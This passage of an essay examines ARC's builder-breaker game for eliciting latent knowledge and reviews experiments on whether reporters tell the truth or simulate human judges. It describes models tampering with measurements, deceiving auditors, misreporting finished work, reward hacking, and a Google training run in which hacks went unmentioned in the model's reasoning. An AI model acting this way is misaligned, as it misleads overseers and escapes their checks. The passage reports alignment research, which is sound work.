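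He granted that this argument might fail. But he often saw people conclude from the wireheading story that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work, when the useful question was under what conditions an agent would model its training so precisely. To study that question experimentally, he suggested taking an agent trained by imitation, finding the concepts that influence its decisions, and watching which of them reinforcement learning strengthens. If researchers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, they would have to go by their current probabilities, but if they have time to learn more, they shouldn't abandon a simple scheme over a doubt they could reduce.

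Some invented numbers show how much they could lose. Suppose researchers reject five schemes because of five failure stories, each with a 30% chance of being true, and each scheme works unless its story is true. If the stories are independent, the chance that at least one of the rejected schemes works is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998

The researchers wouldn't know which one, but they might find out through experiments. If all five stories depend on the same fact about training, the chance is only 70%. ELK is probably closer to this case, because most of the bad reporters are variations on the human simulator.

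### Demski's replies

Demski answered that a builder can challenge a counterexample with the same kind of argument Turner had given. He thinks of the game as a search, in which a counterexample makes some schemes look less promising and researchers return to them if they get stuck elsewhere. If researchers treat every counterexample as conclusive and never go back, the fault may lie in how they play the game. And if the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it next.

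He admitted to a bias against such tests, because he didn't see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to far more capable ones. He compared this to judging the land beyond the next hill by checking only this side. He also thought AI safety needed very rigorous arguments, because humanity may get only one chance. He thought an untrained person who has to design a bridge in a day should probably deliver no design, and he similarly preferred not to build powerful AI yet, if that was an option.

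Turner conceded that the game would be productive if the builder defended reinforcement learning and the breaker asked which training algorithm the builder was assuming. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, which might not be how Demski played it. He also confirmed that most of his point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty.

Demski's replies help a builder less under ARC's rules, which count even very unlikely test cases. Even if an experiment showed that one agent never modelled its own training, a story about a more capable agent would still be consistent with that result, so the scheme would stay rejected. The builder would need either a finding general enough to contradict the story or a stated assumption that the experiment made easier to believe.

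### What stayed in dispute

Demski and Turner still disagreed about large networks. Demski argued that a big enough network contains, by chance, some small subnetworks that pursue reward and others that seek diamonds. Both kinds do well in training, so something else has to favour the diamond-seeking ones. Turner expected simplicity to do this. Gradient descent moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, and he thought this would mostly lead away from motives that require a model of the training process.

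Demski said a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out such models would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI, but he doubted the obvious measures would work. The shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well contain a model of our universe, and a small circuit that performs complex tasks also has to model the world in some depth. As far as he knew, everyone who had tried to make the argument from simplicity had failed.

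Turner replied that he was claiming less than this. He agreed that the agent might eventually model its training and even deceive people. But he said that early in training a network has only simple features, such as detectors for edges in an image, and that these influence what it learns later. He also thought Demski's argument proved too much, because it would apply to any loss function, even a perfect one.

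They disagreed, too, about an agent that ends up wanting both diamonds and reward. Turner thought this could be fine, because plans that appealed to several motives would win out over plans that served only one. Demski thought it depended on how the agent combined its motives. He gave an example with two hypotheses about what is valuable. The first gives option 1 a value of 1 and option 2 a value of 2, and the second reverses them. If the agent gives the first hypothesis probability p and maximises expected value, it compares

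- option 1: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p
- option 2: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

With p = 0.51 these come to 1.49 and 1.51, so the agent always takes option 2 and the second hypothesis has no influence. An agent that bargained between the hypotheses would toss a coin, which gives each hypothesis an average of 1.5. Demski wasn't convinced that trained networks would bargain by default.

By this point they had moved from arguing about the game to arguing about how networks learn, which is roughly what Turner had wanted.

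### A version with probabilities

Demski's essay also describes a version of the game in which the builder claims only that a scheme is probably safe. A builder who thinks a counterexample is improbable has to state an assumption that makes it so. This version would suit the commenter who wanted to assume that a certain error by an agent's predictor was very unlikely.

In the comments, Demski illustrated this version with coins. Suppose the builder's argument requires at least one coin to land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. For n fair, independent coins, the chance of that is (1/2)ⁿ. With ten coins it is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the probability has more than 300 million zeros after the decimal point, so the builder can ignore it. Taken literally, the rule in the ELK report would let the breaker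 win in both cases, since a billion tails in a row is logically and physically possible.

The billion coins are reassuring only if they are fair and independent. If there is a one in a million chance that somebody supplied coins with tails on both sides, the chance of all tails is at least one in a million, however many coins there are. Copies of a trained model likewise all share the same flaws, so running more of them does little to ensure that at least one behaves well.

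A counterexample proves less in this version. In ARC's game, one failure story is enough to reject a scheme x. In Demski's game, a failure story s establishes only that

Pr(x fails) ≥ Pr(s)

and researchers drop the scheme if the risk is more than they can accept. Demski added that they shouldn't look at one story alone. An improbable counterexample may make it obvious that the breaker could produce many similar ones, and together these may be too probable to dismiss.

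The breaker can also look for gaps in the builder's reasoning. If a case fits all the stated assumptions but ends badly, the argument for safety is incomplete. The scheme may still be safe, but the builder has to give a more detailed argument or add an assumption.

Extra arguments can make a scheme safer in this version. Demski describes a plan with three assumptions and three separate arguments for its safety, each of which needs a different two of the assumptions. Suppose each assumption is independently 90% likely to be true. One argument alone holds with probability 0.9², or 81%. At least one of the three holds if two or more assumptions are true, which has probability

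3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 0.97

Under ARC's rules, the breaker could still describe a world in which two assumptions fail.

Demski's example of good work in this spirit is the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimises. It might consider the plans a person could come up with, rank them by how good they look, and choose at random from the top 1%. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but looks excellent, which is the kind of plan an ordinary planner tends to find. The quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to choose any given plan as someone picking at random from all the plans, so its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound is guaranteed if the assumption about the plans is true, but it doesn't ensure safety in every case.

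The two standards also lead to different conclusions from the same theorem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect throughout training. Someone who insists on certainty has to give up all such strategies, but someone playing Demski's version can still ask whether one of them would produce an honest agent 99.9% of the time, since the theorem doesn't settle that. Demski himself expected that training would have to use loss functions that depend on the network's internals.

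The probabilistic version requires probabilities that researchers don't have. For example, nobody can calculate the chance that gradient descent finds a human simulator. ARC's rules avoid this problem, but they treat remote dangers the same as likely ones.

### Simple models and real networks

The test may also be too strict because many failure stories involve models unlike any real network, such as a program that simulates physics or one large Bayes net. Christiano agrees that these models are unrealistic, but he expects powerful models to take some steps that resemble deduction or Bayesian updating. He also doubts that a scheme that fails on simple cognition would work on complex cognition.

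His main reason is that he hadn't seen any scheme that relied on complexity to work. A more complex model is more likely to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. Suppose a model has 20 independent parts. If each has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that they all are is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But if a scheme needs only one part that people can easily understand, and each part has a 10% chance of being one, the chance that the model has at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

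So Christiano's inference is strong for schemes that need every part of a model to behave well, but weaker for schemes that need only one good part, as a scheme for ELK might. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor in which a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room. They say it would then be relatively easy to get the answer, either by examining neurons or by training a reporter with a penalty on complexity. People might still pick a neuron that represents what a person would believe about the diamond, but its connections to other neurons might reveal the mistake. The problem is hard when familiar concepts correspond to very complicated functions of the network's internal state. If training tends to produce simple representations, a scheme that looks for them could fail on an invented Bayes net and still work on real networks.

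Christiano's method allows for this possibility, but the builder has to state the regularity as an assumption and argue that it will hold for future networks too. Experiments on current models can provide evidence for it, though Demski's doubt about the next hill also applies here.

The ELK report replies that it would be strange for a reporter to be honest about a realistic, messy predictor yet fail on something as simple as a Bayes net. It reports trying several other simple test cases and finding similar counterexamples in all of them. It also says that mess probably won't make honesty easier to train, and may well make it harder.

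Christiano and colleagues allow that an AI's messiness may delay the failure. In their deliberately crude example, a method that works on Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy AI with up to 10¹², because most of the AI's parameters don't belong to one large model of the world. The scheme still fails eventually, as in the worst-case argument, but a developer might never train a network that large, or might have AI help in finding a better scheme by then. Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on this, because they fear that a method that works for AI at about human level could break down soon afterwards, with too little time to replace it.

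### Judging the arguments

People can also reject a good scheme because they misjudge a failure story. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's loss. Ordinary science lacks a single number, but researchers can run further experiments or check the mathematics. People can evaluate what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences.

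Carlsmith puts some alignment research in this last group, including proposing and criticising schemes that nobody can test yet, and gives early work on iterated amplification and debate as examples. Part of his concern is that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but may lack it for an AI researcher, so they would have to rely more on judging the work itself. An AI breaker could produce failure stories much faster than people could decide which were plausible.

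His description fits only part of the ELK work. Comparing program lengths in the Game of Life is close to mathematics, which people are fairly good at checking. But deciding that a story needs no more detail is much closer to conceptual research, and Shah doubted he could reproduce that step.

Christiano and colleagues share the general worry about alignment theory, but they think the game gives strong enough feedback for real progress because their rules require every scheme and counterexample to have a precise version. A comment in *Eli's shortform feed* also recommends the game, called "maker-breaker" there, for getting good feedback on alignment ideas, and says people just don't put in the effort.

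Both defences are more convincing for the schemes researchers accept than for those they reject. A builder who proposes a bad scheme may soon hear a counterexample. But if a breaker wins with a story that would never happen, nothing in the game reveals the mistake unless the builder keeps arguing or somebody tries the scheme.

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a November 2025 post by tsvibt, advises researchers to question their own rejections of proposals. When a proposal fails, they should draw a sweeping conclusion, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. Tsvibt, who had worked on the problem for about a decade, also advises people to play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and to begin with complete proposals, because someone who works only on components may not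 notice that the hard part of the problem has moved to a different component.

Trying to refute the conclusion partly answers Turner, because a researcher who decides that ordinary reinforcement learning can't work then has to look for conditions under which it would. But tsvibt expects less from experiments than Turner does. In the post, tsvibt warns that researchers who stick to neat empirical and mathematical questions will miss the hard parts of the problem, and in the comments compares most current alignment research to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon by sketching it more carefully. tsvibt acknowledges offering the advice without evidence, and gives no example of a scheme that someone rejected and later rescued by following it.

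## What experiments show about the human-simulator story

Turner wanted researchers to test failure stories before they dropped the schemes those stories ruled out. The main story in the ELK report is that a model trained on human judgements learns to give the answers people would believe, even when it has information showing that those answers are wrong. An experiment can show that this happens, or how often it happens under given conditions. Once it has been observed, a builder can no longer argue that the story contradicts known facts.

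A negative result settles much less. If someone trains 96 reporters independently under the same conditions and finds no human simulators, they can be 95% confident that the rate under those conditions is below about 3%, because at any higher rate they would probably have seen at least one. But training a reporter on a larger predictor, or on one that uses stranger concepts, might still produce a human simulator, so the breaker still wins under ARC's rules.

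Experimenters can't tell whether a reporter is honest unless they know the right answers, but ELK is about questions that nobody can check. So they usually choose questions that people can check and leave some of the answers out of the training data.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) further trained eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition raises the first digit of the true answer by one, so it accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

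The researchers then looked for the right answer inside the model. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from these numbers, so it can serve as a reporter. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output is also the right answer. A probe could therefore fit the training data by learning either to report the truth or to predict the output. The ELK report describes the same ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator.

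Bob's prompts separate the two. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random true example above a random false one, so guessing earns 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes that had learned the right answers on Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best type therefore recovered

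(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75% with unrounded figures.

This result favours the direct translator, but it depends on which layer is probed. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer regardless of the model's output, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. The researchers used only the training questions to choose a layer, taking the earliest one where the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer.

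The experiment is also much easier than ELK. The models had learned from correct labels on Alice's prompts, which favored representing the truth in terms people use. Bob's mistakes follow short rules, whereas a human simulator has to predict what a person would conclude from the evidence.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of the anomaly detection that ARC later pursued. They fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, with no examples from Bob, and used it to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Its best average AUROC was 0.95. The detector could have been responding only to the name Bob, but it did worse on three sets of questions where the model's behaviour hardly differed between the two names, which suggests that it was detecting more than the name.

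### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the SmartVault in which the vault is a list in a short Python program and the diamond is an item in the list. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the code for the shine and description measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. All three measurements still look right.

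The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, about 10% of which contained successful tampering. The researchers gave the model the measurements for every program but didn't say where the tampering was. A classifier trained on the trusted programs might learn to predict whether the diamond is there, or only whether all three measurements will look good. In the second case it acts as a human simulator, predicting what a person who sees the measurements and trusts them would believe.

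The researchers scored each technique by how often it rated a real diamond above a successful fake. On this dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a classifier trained on the true answers. According to its text, none did, but according to its summary table, all four did.

One of these techniques uses tampering that only partly works. If the shine looks right but the printed description doesn't, something has probably interfered with the vault. A probe can learn to recognise such cases and then look for the same signs where all the measurements agree. This wouldn't help against an AI whose tampering never left the measurements in disagreement.

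The techniques did less well on the other three datasets. One consists of GPT-4-written stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and sometimes deceives its auditor. A classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the stories contained enough information to catch the deception. But some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate a successful deception above a real profit. A probe that only predicted the audit should score about 0.5, because the audit looks good in both cases. These probes had apparently learned some other feature that favored deceptions over real profits.

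Honest reporting didn't emerge reliably even when people understood every example. But the experiments leave out much of the ELK story. Roger and colleagues wrote the vault's tampering methods themselves, so the tampering didn't come from an AI searching for plans that look good. The vault predictor had only 350 million parameters, and it had to predict three measurements, not a person's beliefs.

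### Searching for knowledge without labels

If a reporter goes wrong by imitating the people who wrote its labels, one remedy is to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for something in the activations that behaves as knowledge should. The researchers add "Yes" to a question and then "No", and a probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

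[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

added up over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Knowledge satisfies both conditions, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can also achieve the best possible loss. For example, a probe could ignore the answer and check whether the question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Otherwise, it sets p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

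The proof doesn't show which feature a probe will learn, so the researchers, who included Shah, tested this with film reviews and a model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many probes classified the prompts by the added word instead.

In a test closer to the ELK story, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not whether the review was positive. In another test, Alice stated no opinion about the text in question, and the prompt only showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then gave the answer Alice would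 have given about a new company, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting points.

These results favour a reporter that says what someone else believes. But in a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the film-review result. The probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, which wouldn't require any model of her beliefs. Showing that a reporter gives the same answers as a human simulator therefore doesn't show that it works like one. The problem did not extend to a probe trained on correct answers, which did well in all of these experiments.

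Burns hoped that a model would contain only a few features that look like knowledge, so that people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

Newer tests found much the same problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for the factual correctness of public statements, and others asked for their political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning in both cases. The researchers also added a distracting feature to maths problems. Performance fell most for the features that stood out most to the model, and the most prominent one they tried was a character agreeing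 with one of the solutions.

They also tested what happens when bad cases are rare, as successful tampering might be, by training methods to detect malicious computer commands on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. In a third test, they mixed maths problems with political value judgements to see whether a method would be less confident about questions that have no factual answer. No method did reliably well on all three challenges. Combining several predictors or adding labelled easy questions helped only partly.

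The ELK report concentrates on two kinds of reporter, the direct translator and the human simulator. The experiments suggest that a reporter can also fail in ways that have little to do with what its judges believe, for example by confusing truth with political leaning.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The baseline scheme in the ELK report depends on the reporter staying honest when it moves from questions people can answer to questions they can't. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measures a related ability. It trains and tests several families of language models on six benchmarks, with questions sorted into ten levels of difficulty estimated from models' performance. Training helped less the further apart the training and test levels were, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

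A drop in accuracy on hard questions is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train on easy questions alone, but it doesn't support the human-simulator story, because the model may lack the knowledge to answer the hard ones. For a counterexample, the breaker has to show that the model's answer contradicts knowledge it has.

The quirky models come closer, because experimenters could read the right answer from the same models when the prompt mentioned Alice. With those models, training probes on easy questions reduced their performance on hard ones only slightly. Canavan and colleagues tested a bigger difference between easy and hard questions, going from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger to problems people might really need help with. Their easy-to-hard methods were among those that did not reliably handle distracting features.

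The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. Alice's easy and hard questions came from the same task, so a probe could use much the same feature for both. In ELK, the hard cases differ in kind from the easy ones because they involve tampering that people can't recognise. The experiments with a larger gap between training and test questions are therefore probably the better guide, though they too were tested on questions with known answers.

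### Getting a model to disclose what it knows

Researchers have also tried to recover knowledge that a model has learned not to reveal. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

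This shows that a model can hold a fact it never states and that people can sometimes uncover it. But the training included no judge with mistaken beliefs for a human simulator to simulate. The hidden fact was also a single word, which is easy to recognise once found, whereas the ELK report's harder cases involve knowledge that may have no simple form in human terms.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, whereas other methods train a separate network to interpret the activations. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. Better access would help an honest persona, but a persona trained only on cases people can judge could still learn to say what they would accept rather than what the model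 knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* comes close to accepting this. Its method is to ask for what an ideal evaluator would want, which in effect is an attempt to improve the judge that the model simulates. Whether that is enough depends on whether the model can simulate a judge who knows things that no judge in its training knew.

Models also misreport their own work when nobody has trained them to. *why do models task game* describes this mainly in the language model DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. A typical line before a misleading summary was "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist.

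A human simulator wouldn't need a plan to deceive either, since it would produce the account a reader would believe. So we would expect these summaries if the story were true. But we would also expect them from a model that habitually writes confident summaries without checking what it did. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence that the model represented the fact it misreported.

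### Google's penalty on written reasoning

The clearest recent case of training making a model less open was an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly.

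Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

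These percentages measure different things. Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. Then

- silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459
- hacks that the model mentioned fell from 888 to about 801.

On that assumption, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer hacks, so the 61% drop in hacking language greatly overstates how much open hacking declined. Anyone who watched only the language would have thought the training was working.

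Google also had a comparable run after it hid the model's thoughts, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change, rather than the model just becoming less talkative as training went on.

The result resembles the ELK story because training rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, and the reasoning became a worse guide to what the model was doing. A person who read the reasoning would have been falsely reassured more often. But the model was leaving something out of its reasoning, not answering a question about its behaviour with what a person would believe, and nobody showed that it had learned to simulate a reader.

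The training signals differ in an even more important way. In the ELK report, the human simulator is a danger even when every label is correct, whereas in Google's run an honest account of a hack earned less reward than silence. This is closer to the case of mistaken labels, which the ELK report set aside, so the direction of Google's result is not surprising. The run adds a measure of how large the effect was in a real model. It was incomplete, since the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end.

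Google could count the silent hacks because it had another way to recognise them in the solutions, but the owner of the SmartVault has no such check.

### Which parts of the story have support

Experiments directly support the claim that a model can represent one thing and output another. Probes on the quirky models' middle layers usually pointed to the right answer even when the models had learned to give a wrong one. Experiments also support the claim that a reporter can fit its training data and then follow the wrong feature elsewhere, sometimes one that matches a person's stated opinion. Google's run shows that pressure on what a judge sees can hide unwanted behaviour from the judge.

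None of these experiments trained a reporter on correct human judgements and then showed that it worked out what people would believe. The experiments with Alice's opinions come closest, but they used no labels, and a simpler explanation fits some of their results.

The claim about size is also untested. In the ELK report, the honest reporter becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, until the human simulator is simpler. The evidence so far points the other way: Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models. But their largest model had 12 billion parameters and answered questions about subjects such as arithmetic and product reviews, where human concepts work well. The breaker's claim is about predictors that have moved beyond those concepts.

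A closer test would use facts that people can't check during training but can check afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of Neptune's position before its discovery. Astronomers had inferred the position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly observed the planet until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the predicted position. A model with better data might have calculated the true position a week earlier. An honest reporter would have given that position, while a human simulator would have given the astronomers' estimate. Researchers could set up similar tests by withholding an instrument's readings from the judges until training ends. Such tests would still leave out the worst cases in the ELK report, which involve facts that people can never check.
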